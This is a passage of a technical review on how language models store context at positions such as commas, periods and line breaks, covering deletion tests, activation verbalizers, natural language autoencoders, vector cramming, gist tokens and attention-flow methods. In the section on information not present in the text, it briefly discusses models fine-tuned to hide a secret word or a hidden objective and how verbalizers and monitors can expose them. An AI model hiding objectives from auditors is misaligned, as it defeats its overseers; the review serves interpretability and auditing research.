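| Mistral-7B | 0.423 / 0.373 | 0.411 / 0.322 | 0.413 / 0.368 | 0.359 / 0.324 | 0.392 / 0.312 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 / 0.420 | 0.391 / 0.377 | 0.386 / 0.386 | 0.347 / 0.334 | 0.377 / 0.387 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.362 / 0.366 | 0.348 / 0.333 | 0.356 / 0.348 | 0.332 / 0.326 | 0.346 / 0.308 |

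Removing both stop words and punctuation lowered Llama-3-8B's scores further, to 0.351 and 0.307. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important context in these tokens.

Deleting a word removes an activation but also changes the text. Without its stop words, "The boat went from Maria to her brother" becomes "boat went Maria brother", and a reader can no longer tell who ended up with the boat. Deletion also shifts every later token and produces text that is rare in training data. Removing punctuation lowered the four models' MMLU scores by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and the result might be similar if commas stored no information.

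The damage doesn't follow the reconstruction scores closely either. Determiners were among the best tokens for recovering the prefix, but deleting all articles left Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong-4k essentially unchanged. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's selective deletions hurt Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark did (0.314 and 0.322). If the harm came from losing tokens that store context, deleting fewer of them should have done less harm.

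None of the conditions deletes an equal number of nouns, verbs or adjectives, so the experiment can't show that models depend on minor tokens more than on other words. Even a matched deletion would test how much the words matter, not how much the vectors at their positions matter. Testing the activation requires keeping the comma in the input and changing only the vector at its position.

### Continuing a nearly empty prompt

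If a model can read its own activations, researchers don't need to train a reader. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a general framework for this. A researcher takes an activation from one prompt, inserts it at a chosen position and layer of a second prompt, and lets the model continue from there. For example, the second prompt might ask for a description of "x", and the researcher would insert the activation at the "x".

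*Unveiling LLMs* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find which facts Llama 2 7B represents while it checks a claim such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day". They replaced the embedding of the "x" with activations from the claim, and the model wrote out facts in a logical notation. A single activation from a punctuation mark produced meaningless text, and one from the last token of the claim gave information about a single word. They therefore summed the activations of nouns and verbs, and found that including all tokens, especially stop words, made the results worse. This looks like the opposite of the LLM-Microscope ranking, although the paper mentions the failure with punctuation only in passing and gives no figures for it.

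Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, recovered much more information from the activations at a double line break. They asked Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, with a double line break between the passages. They then gave the model a separate prompt containing only a double line break, replaced its activations at every layer with those from the double line break in the original text, and let the model write. Across 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics, the new passages usually resembled the original second passage.

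To measure the resemblance, Pochinkov and colleagues turned each passage into a vector with a separate model and computed the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way. Passages generated with the transferred activations had an average distance of 0.214 from the original, compared with 0.973 for passages from the bare prompt. The bare prompt is a weak baseline, because the last layer's activation practically determines the first word of the passage, and that word can reveal the topic. They therefore added the original passage's first words to the bare prompt. With one token the distance fell to 0.616, and with two to 0.303, so most of the effect could come from knowing how the passage begins. The transferred activations still gave a significantly lower distance than the prompt with two tokens.

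In informal trials with more complex topics, the generated text reportedly kept only part of the topic. For example, a passage that should have been about alternative energy storage was about alternative energy sources. *Patchscopes*-style methods for reading upcoming text can succeed even with such partial information. *ParaScopes* (2025), which decodes the next paragraph from the residual stream, counts any method that beats chance as a decoder, so recovering a few topic words would be enough.

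The failure at punctuation marks and the success at double line breaks are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Bronzini and colleagues inserted a vector from one layer where the model expects a word embedding. Pochinkov and colleagues put the vector from each layer back into the same layer, at a token of the same type, so the model received it in its usual form. Bronzini and colleagues' method can fail even if the vector contains the information. In later work, copies of a model also produced nonsense when they received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding, until they were trained to describe such activations.

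The two studies also looked for different information. Bronzini and colleagues looked for facts about the claim the model had just read, while Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the topic of the passage the model was about to write. The model could get that topic only from its instructions, so the double line break had carried part of the instructions forward and had not necessarily summarized the passage it closed. The breadcrumbs account predicts this, because the topic helps the model choose the next word. In the transplanted run, the model had only the double line break to attend to, whereas in the original run it could have read the topic directly from the instructions.

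### Natural language autoencoders

Training a model to describe activations normally requires examples of correct descriptions, which nobody has. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids the need for such examples by training two models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must contain much of what distinguishes this activation from others.

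The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder whose embedding the researcher replaces with h. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the same model, cut off after the layer that h comes from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the average error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low error more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

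FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective does not require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, and the two models learn to translate between these summaries and the activation at each snippet's last token. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from this style. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that it still depended more on the text's meaning than on its exact form.

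An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean the text contains 70 percent of the information in the activation, because small differences between activations hardly affect the score, even if they identify the prefix. The same is true of the binary autoencoder. Descriptions that read like summaries are also poor evidence that the activation summarizes the preceding text, because the warm start trained the verbalizer to write such summaries from activations at randomly chosen positions. It will produce something like a summary whether the activation comes from a noun or a period.

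The accuracy of the descriptions is more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted individual claims about the input from the descriptions and had another model check them. Many were false, and the error rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. An activation that held the gist of a passage without its details could lead to roughly this pattern of errors, but so could a verbalizer that recovered a few nearby words and guessed the rest.

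### Line breaks and brackets

In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break.

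When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

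In another case, a system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the closing markup bracket after the code strongly encoded the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions for that position and added the resulting difference to the activation there. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The original behavior was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public interface. Still, the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed information about the preceding code rather than simply promoting a particular word.

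Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compare neighboring positions in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They put single words into a chat prompt, combined their activations as in a well-known test of word vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the verbalizer would name the fourth word, "queen". With vectors from the word's own position, it did so 80 to 87 percent of the time in four models. At the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 54 percent. At the token that names the assistant's role, the verbalizer mentioned none of the words in any model. At the line break just before the answer, the fourth word reappeared in 87 percent of descriptions for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, but not for the other three.

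Information can therefore be unreadable at one position and readable at a later one, perhaps because attention retrieves it again from the original word. In the chat format, the token after the role name is fixed, whereas at the line break the model has to predict the start of an answer. Like the results for the rhyme and the double line break between passages, this is evidence that line breaks can hold information the model needs for the text that follows. None of the three experiments tests whether the line break holds a summary of the whole preceding passage.

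### Rewriting the input

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) question whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the input. They tested earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses, giving the verbalizer activations from a text that mentions the country. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64 percent correctly when it read the text itself. A trained verbalizer that received activations from every position also averaged 64 percent. The method from *Patchscopes*, which used one activation, averaged 38 percent, even though it had several attempts at each question, one for each layer that received the activation, and only one had to contain the correct answer.

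In a second test, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from a single activation. Another model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. This two-step procedure matched *Patchscopes* on about half of the six tasks. When asked which sport an athlete plays, it scored at most 49 percent, compared with 73 percent for *Patchscopes*. A verbalizer may therefore work partly by recovering the input and answering from that.

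A verbalizer that only recovers the input reveals little about how a model reasons, but recovering the input is the goal when measuring what one position holds about the text before it. Li and colleagues also found a problem that affects both uses. When the verbalizer contained facts that the model under study lacked, it made up answers from those facts. Similarly, if the activation at the period ending a sentence contained only "Maria", "boat" and some trace of a sale, a fluent verbalizer could still fill in the rest and write a complete account of the sentence.

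Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders also quote the context word for word in some of their descriptions. They point out that a description of fewer than 500 tokens can't repeat a longer context in full. It could still easily include the last few sentences. They also trained a simpler reader to write out the previous 1 to 50 tokens from one activation. After both kinds of reader were given the same further training in answering questions about activations, the simpler one often did about as well as those that had started as natural language autoencoders. This suggests that recovering nearby text accounts for much of what such readers can do.

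To show that a period's activation summarizes a passage, a description of that activation would have to contain correct details from much earlier in the passage that a reader couldn't guess from the last few words, and more of them than a description of a neighboring position's activation. The general scores for natural language autoencoders don't include this comparison.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

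*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to using reconstruction to test whether a description is true. A description only has to pick out the right activation, and it can do that while being wrong about what the activation represents or does. The paper's example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first hints at why Texas matters for the answer. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, they would get the same score.

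Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the truth of a description affects reconstruction. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, although the difference was unreliable for individual texts. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting related false claims also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. The reconstructor may therefore respond to how close a claim is to the right topic, and true claims are usually the closest. Šekrst and Geld accept that edits such as replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" affect the model, but the evidence for this is the change in the model's output, not the reconstruction score.

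Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the reconstructor can distinguish a true description from a false one. The study used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one activation near the end of each conversation. It treated the verbalizer's description as true and compared the reconstruction from it with reconstructions from rival descriptions. The verbalizer's description gave a reconstruction closer to the actual activation in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with rivals that changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 95 percent interval for the latter figure, 47.1 to 72.8 percent, includes the 50 percent expected by chance.

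The angles between vectors explain the poor result with false claims. The reconstruction was about 22 degrees from the actual activation to begin with. Changing one claim to a false one increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using the description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the result, because the reconstructor handled text from outside the pair quite well. The median paraphrase by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as far as a description of another conversation did.

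The experiment covers one autoencoder, and its estimate for single false claims comes from 35 conversations. It also relies on the original descriptions being true, which is doubtful because verbalizers often make false claims. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" wouldn't turn a true description into a false one, and such cases would push the result toward chance.

For the sentence about Maria, a high reconstruction score would therefore be poor evidence that the verbalizer got the verb right, because descriptions with "sold" and "bought" might produce nearly the same vector. The verb could still be perfectly recoverable from the activation at the period, and a linear probe might detect the difference that the autoencoder misses.

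### Information that the text doesn't reveal

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that verbalizers do more than rewrite the input, because otherwise the model should do at least as well with the text itself.

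The descriptions evidently provided information that was missing from Qwen3-8B's answers when it read the text directly. That information was still in the text, though, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. Some of the advantage may come from the verbalizer's extra training in describing texts, so a fairer comparison would give the same training to a model that reads the text. The result also doesn't show how much information one position holds, because each answer drew on several activations.

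A stricter test uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without revealing it. The word doesn't appear in the input, so a verbalizer can't find it by recovering the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 such versions of each of four models. They gave the fine-tuned and original models the same neutral prompts, subtracted one activation from the other at each position, and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. For most words, the verbalizer named the word much more often for the model trained to hide it than for the others. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which it mentioned for nearly all models.

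The verbalizers came from the original models and had no access to the fine-tuned models' secrets, so information already in the verbalizers' weights can't explain the results. This makes the test stronger than an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which the verbalizer revealed the hidden objective of a specially trained model. That verbalizer started as a copy of the trained model, so its own weights might already have contained the objective.

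Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained the verbalizer further on differences between activations and rewarded it for naming the secret. On seven words not used in this training, the share of descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent. Other models' secret words mostly appeared less than 2 percent of the time. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

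The secret word was easiest to recover at positions before the user's prompt. Activations there are the same for every prompt, so the word must have come from the fine-tuned weights rather than the conversation. These tests show that a verbalizer can report information that isn't in the text, but they don't measure how well a position condenses the text before it.

More training doesn't necessarily make a verbalizer's descriptions more complete. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving throughout training, while descriptions became less useful for judging a book's period or identifying the method behind a math answer. Details that contribute little to reconstruction may drop out of the text even if they remain in the activation. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones for a short final phase made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the same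 rewards throughout training made them vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the verbalizer more than one activation. Adding vectors from other layers at the same position helped it find some secret words that were easier to read in early layers. Adding a weighted average of the activations at all earlier positions helped it judge a book's period but made little difference on the other tests. That small effect is only weak evidence that one position already holds most of the relevant information, because the reconstructor still had to recover only the activation at the current position. Reporting information held only at earlier positions would have done little to improve the reconstruction.

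## Vectors and positions trained to hold a passage

Probes and verbalizers read whatever a model happens to store at a position. Researchers have also trained single vectors and positions to store as much text as possible. These experiments show how much a vector or position can hold after such training. They can't show what an ordinary model stores at a comma, because that model wasn't trained to store text there.

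### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, searched for a single vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text. They put a trainable vector m in front of the text, in the place of a token's embedding, and left the model's weights unchanged. At each step the model receives m and the correct text so far, and predicts the next token. Gradient descent adjusts only m, to minimize the total cross-entropy of the text:

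L(m) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each text needed its own search of up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts. A search counted as successful if the model predicted more than 99 percent of the tokens correctly. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector.

A language model can guess many tokens of an English text unaided, so the vector doesn't have to supply all of them. Kuratov and colleagues isolate its contribution with information gain, the drop in total cross-entropy when the model receives the vector:

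C_H = H(text) − H(text | m)

The table gives the longest texts that met the 99 percent standard and the average information gain, for passages from books and for random sequences of words:

| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Gain in bits, books | Gain in bits, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
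| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

For the Llama models, the gain in bits is about the same for books and random words, although the number of tokens differs by a factor of about two. Each model seems to have a fixed limit on how many bits one vector can supply. One vector is enough to reproduce a text whose cross-entropy is below that limit, and it lowers the cross-entropy of a longer text by about that amount. Random words reach the limit in fewer tokens because they are harder to predict. Fan fiction from after the models' release gave nearly the same results as the books, so the models weren't relying on memorized novels.

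A trained vector holds well below its theoretical limit. An input vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits, enough for about 3,862 arbitrary tokens. Kuratov and colleagues compare this limit with the number of additional tokens that the model predicts correctly because of the vector, which is 1,094 on average, or 28 percent. This comparison treats every additional token as if it were arbitrary and took 17 bits to specify. The vector actually supplies 4,866 of a possible 65,536 bits, or about 7 percent. It also takes up more storage than the plain text.

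Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, 14 times its single-vector maximum of 512.

### Requiring perfect reconstruction

A vector can reach 99 percent accuracy and still fail to make the model reproduce the passage. Accuracy is measured by giving the model the correct text so far at each step, so one wrong prediction can't affect the next. When the model generates text freely, each token depends on those it has already written. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors with 99.1 percent accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B led to only 0.4 percent accuracy in free generation. The model got the first two tokens wrong, which threw off the rest of the text. In another run, vectors with 99.96 percent accuracy averaged 40 percent in free generation, but the results varied so much that some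 texts must have come out nearly complete and others hardly at all.

Their progressive method starts with only the first token of the text as its target and adjusts the vector until the model reproduces it. It then adds one token at a time, continuing from the same vector, until it can no longer reach 100 percent accuracy within a set number of steps. If the model predicts every token correctly given the correct preceding text, it will also reproduce the text when generating freely. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, close to the original figure. Restricting the search to 256 adjustable directions per text raised the average to 1,697, which suggests that the limit depends partly on how good the search is.

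The limit also depends on the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers, trained it briefly to repair the damage and repeated the experiment. The model reproduced 119 tokens on average with one layer, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. In a separate experiment, they trained a different vector for every layer, and Llama-3.1-8B then predicted every token of an 8,192-token text correctly. A comma in a running model also has a different vector at every layer that later tokens can use, so one position might hold more information than one vector can.

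Between 30 and 100 directions account for 99 percent of the variation among the vectors along one search path, even though each vector has at least 2,048 entries. Vectors that encode the same text can still lie far apart. Searches that started from the same point but used different step sizes moved in nearly perpendicular directions and ended at equally good vectors, which were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the start. Kuratov and colleagues had already found that vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and that some points on a straight line between two good vectors produced errors.

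These vectors also don't behave like summaries, which should be much the same for texts with the same meaning. In one example, changing a text to lowercase made the search follow a very different path. The number of steps needed to add a token correlated with the token's surprisal under the unmodified model, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59 in four models.

A crammed vector can make a model worse at using the text it encodes. Tarasov and colleagues put such vectors before the original text, kept the full text after it, and tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could still pick the most plausible of four continuations. Its accuracy fell from 61.9 to about 41 percent. When models had to write out answers to MMLU questions, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the crammed vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on the continuation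 test, but the model could then no longer reconstruct the text from the vector. The vector seems to make the model recite the text without giving it information it can use for other purposes.

Cramming proves that vectors with this capacity exist. But the search works backward from the finished text, so it may find vectors that the model would never produce in an ordinary forward pass.

### Combining activations from several positions

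Researchers can also build such a vector from the model's own activations. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name:" and combined its activations at layer 12 into one vector. In a second run, they gave the model only a country's name and a placeholder, and replaced the placeholder's activation at layer 2 with the combined vector.

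They first chose the weights by hand. With weights that increased from the first token to the last, the model named the right capital 56.4 percent of the time. A sum of three activations, those at "capital", "city" and the final colon, raised this to 80.2 percent, and adding the two sums together gave 85.1 percent. The information about the task was therefore not spread evenly over the instruction. The experiment didn't measure how much of it the colon held, because no version used the colon alone.

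The handmade vector did not work on the chat-tuned version of the model, where accuracy stayed near 5.9 percent. Ardoin and colleagues also trained a small network to give each activation a weight, and used the weighted sum in the same way as the handmade vector. With this learned vector, the chat-tuned model was right 85.4 percent of the time on test prompts for eight simple tasks, compared with 86.9 percent with the full instruction and 34.0 percent with neither. On three tasks outside the training data, accuracy was 63.0 percent with the learned vector and 95.0 percent with the full instruction.

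The learned weights were usually highest at content words. Across 100 versions of a question about a company's industry, the highest weight fell on "industry", "field" or "sector" in 85 and on the final punctuation mark in 10. The question mark had the second-highest weight in 75, so it evidently contributed something useful. But the combined vector pools information from the whole instruction, so no single position needs to hold all of it.

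### Gist tokens

A model can also learn to do the compression itself. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) added a new token to the vocabulary and placed it between an instruction and its input. They changed the attention mask so that in "Translate French: [gist] The cat", the tokens of "The cat" can attend to the gist token but not to "Translate French". They then trained the model on instructions and answers as usual. The answer can depend on the instruction only through the gist token, so the model has to learn to store the relevant information at that position. Later tokens read it through the gist token's keys and values at every layer, so the instruction doesn't have to fit into a single vector.

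A single gist token worked about as well as ten. Mu and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on instructions that were not in its training data and had ChatGPT compare the gist model's answers with those of a similar model that could read the full instruction. The gist model won 49.7 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. A model that never saw the instruction won 25.4 percent, and one that saw only a single keyword won 29.3 percent. On handwritten instructions, which were less like the training data, the gist model won 45.8 percent. The handwritten instructions averaged about 26 tokens, so replacing them with one gist token gives the 26-fold compression the paper reports.

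Following an instruction doesn't require remembering its exact words, and the method works less well on longer texts. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) studied models that compress a long text one segment at a time. The models tended to lose details that didn't fit the theme of the text, and they had difficulty reproducing long identifiers exactly. They also predicted tokens less well at the start of each segment, where they depend most on the compressed text. *UniGist* (2025) found the same pattern and suggests that it arises because nearby uncompressed words are enough for good predictions toward the end of a segment, so training on those tokens does little to teach the model to use the compressed text.

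Several gist tokens may also duplicate one another. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) reports that they often attend to much the same parts of a text and cover other parts weakly. Even when a mask makes certain positions the main route to earlier text, training doesn't ensure that they cover all of it.

An ordinary model has no such mask, so its later tokens can still attend to the original words. Gist tokens therefore show only that a model can learn to summarize an instruction at one position when a mask keeps later tokens from attending to the instruction itself.

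### SepLLM, trained from scratch

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar mask to existing punctuation. Each token can attend to the first few tokens of the text, the n tokens nearest to it and all earlier separators, such as commas, periods and line breaks. Once "Maria sold the old boat." is more than n tokens back, a later token can no longer attend to "sold", but it can still attend to the period. Information about the verb can reach the later token through the period or through a chain of tokens that passed it along from layer to layer.

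Chen and colleagues trained a model with this mask from scratch, using the design of Pythia-160M and about 300 billion tokens of text. On the LAMBADA benchmark, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 33.2 percent with n = 128, compared with 33.3 percent for an ordinary model, and needed to store only 32 percent as many keys and values. With n = 64, it scored 29.0 percent. A model that could attend only to the initial and nearest tokens scored 26.7 percent.

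These results show that a model can learn to use separators as a substitute for much of the earlier text, but not that punctuation is especially suited to this. A model trained to rely on every tenth token might have learned to store information there. With n = 64, the model with separators also stored 25 percent of the full number of keys and values, compared with 15 percent for the model without them.

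### The same mask on an unmodified model

Chen and colleagues also applied the mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any further training, which is more relevant to ordinary commas. They tested it on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU. The middle row of the table keeps more of the nearest tokens, to make up for the missing separators:

| What each token can attend to | Keys and values stored, math | Accuracy, math | Accuracy, MMLU |
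|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 100% | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Initial tokens and nearest 380 | 47.5% | 71.4% | 63.4% |
| Initial tokens, nearest 256 and all separators | 47.4% | 77.2% | 64.7% |

The model did almost as well when it kept separators as it did with full attention. On math, it did clearly better with separators than with a similar number of other tokens. It also did much better than a version that kept tokens at fixed intervals. Chen and colleagues conclude that separators hold condensed information about their segments.

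The math result has a simpler explanation, though. A short problem and the model's solution usually fit within the nearest 256 tokens, so the model can still read the question directly. The separators further back belong mostly to the worked examples, whose details don't affect the answer. These separators may help by preserving the examples' format. Many attention heads also give separators a lot of weight, so removing them could disrupt the model even if they held no information about the text.

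In another test, Chen and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text. They report that SepLLM could usually retrieve the sentence even after discarding the keys and values of all its tokens except any separators, while a method that keeps only the initial and nearest tokens could not. This is better evidence that separators can carry specific content. But the test didn't include a version that kept a few ordinary words instead, so it can't show that separators carry more of this content than other tokens do.

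The paper's explanation of why this works without training is also weak. Chen and colleagues argue that separators are so common that they attract high attention from other tokens, and that tokens with high mutual attention take in more information. But the attention a comma receives from later tokens determines how much information they get from it, not how much it has gathered from earlier ones. A little training with the mask improved the results. The chat-tuned model slightly exceeded its original math score after 200 steps, while the base model needed 500. Chen and colleagues infer that the chat-tuned model's activations already suited the mask better. The separators of a model trained only to predict text may therefore be less able to replace their segments.

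Separators can also help a model find earlier text without replacing it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuation-aware Hybrid Trainable Sparse Attention for Large Language Models*, divide a text into blocks of 16 tokens and represent each block by a weighted mix of two averages, one over all its keys and one over the keys of its punctuation marks. Each token compares its query with these mixes, then attends to all the tokens in the best-matching blocks. In an unmodified 0.6-billion-parameter model, this method scored 83.5 percent on finding a hidden sentence when it could select only one block, compared with 80.6 percent for a similar method without the punctuation average. With 16 blocks, both scored at or near 100 percent. Because the model still reads the words themselves, the punctuation keys only have to indicate whether a block is worth reading, which takes much less information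 than a summary.

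## Attention flow and context truncation

In an ordinary model, the information in a comma's activation depends largely on what attention heads move there while the model predicts text. Researchers estimate this inflow by tracing attention weights back through the layers, by cutting chosen connections, or by removing earlier text and measuring how much the activation changes. These methods can show at most where an activation's content came from, not whether it can be decoded or whether the model uses it.

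### Attention weights, rollout and maximum flow

A single attention weight doesn't show which words the copied information was about, because a head that reads from the position of "boat" also copies information from earlier words that is stored there.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the weights back to the input tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. It then averages W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual stream carrying each vector forward unchanged:

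A = ½W + ½I

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each input token's share of a later activation. This multiplies the weights along each path between two positions and adds the results for all paths.

Take the three tokens of "Maria left." and a model with two layers. Suppose that after averaging with the identity, the layer-1 rows are (1, 0, 0) for "Maria", (0.25, 0.75, 0) for "left" and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for the period. The period's layer-2 row is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Its rollout is

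0.05 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.05 × (0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.9 × (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) ≈ (0.33, 0.13, 0.54)

Rollout therefore attributes 33 percent of the period's activation to "Maria", 13 percent to "left" and 54 percent to the period itself. The layer-2 weights alone would give "Maria" a much smaller share, because most of that 33 percent arrived in layer 1.

Their second method treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow between two positions. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. "Maria" gets 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.40, "left" gets 0.15 and the period gets 0.60. These add up to more than 1 because the method computes each flow separately.

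Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and maximum flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one input token at a time and ranked the tokens by the effect on the answer. Raw attention in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for maximum flow. The advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared in a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where no method's correlation with the output's sensitivity to each token exceeded 0.14.

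The six-layer model also had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with a mask, both methods favor the first tokens of a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If the three tokens above attended evenly to every token available to them, rollout would give the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24 after two layers. After 32 layers, the first token would get more than 0.999.

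Rollout has done poorly on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with a method that changes attention to each token and records the effect on the output. On a question-answering benchmark, rollout's average precision in finding the relevant words was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. The same paper found that maximum flow requires too much computation for large models. Flow scores may still have practical uses. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), for example, uses a score of this kind to choose which tokens to emphasize in reinforcement learning.

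### What the weights leave out

Suppose the value vectors at "Maria" are close to zero in both layers. Each path from "Maria" to the period includes one step where a head copies from the first position, so almost nothing about "Maria" reaches the period. The rollout share of "Maria" is still 0.33. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a summary of attention, not as a description of how the activations change.

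The simplest correction is to measure the length of the vector that a head adds to the stream, ‖A_ij W_O v_j‖, where A_ij is now the head's own attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Commas, periods and the special token separating two paragraphs received large weights but contributed little. For the separator token, larger weights went with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for other tokens. These figures describe what other tokens receive from a comma. Correcting the comma's own inflow would require applying the same measure to the words it attends to.

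Vector length alone can also mislead, because two long vectors may cancel out and the feed-forward block may change the result. Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), accounts for the rest of the layer. It sets one token's value vector to zero in every head, keeps all attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at the receiving position. The score is the cosine distance between the original output and the new one.

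The paper tested value zeroing on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" masked. Only "pictures" determines whether the verb should be "do" or "does". Raw attention weights identified such words less well than random scores did, while value zeroing did better than every other method across the layers. Its correlation with the effect of blanking out each token was also the highest, but only 0.31 in a fine-tuned model. That figure uses rollout to combine the layers, so it depends on some of rollout's assumptions, including that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, which the paper calls unjustified.

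Value zeroing also counts vectors that carry no information about the text. If a head adds the same vector to the period in every text, that vector can't be used to tell "sold" from "bought", but removing it still changes the output. Replacing a value vector with its average over many texts, instead of with zero, would avoid counting this constant part.

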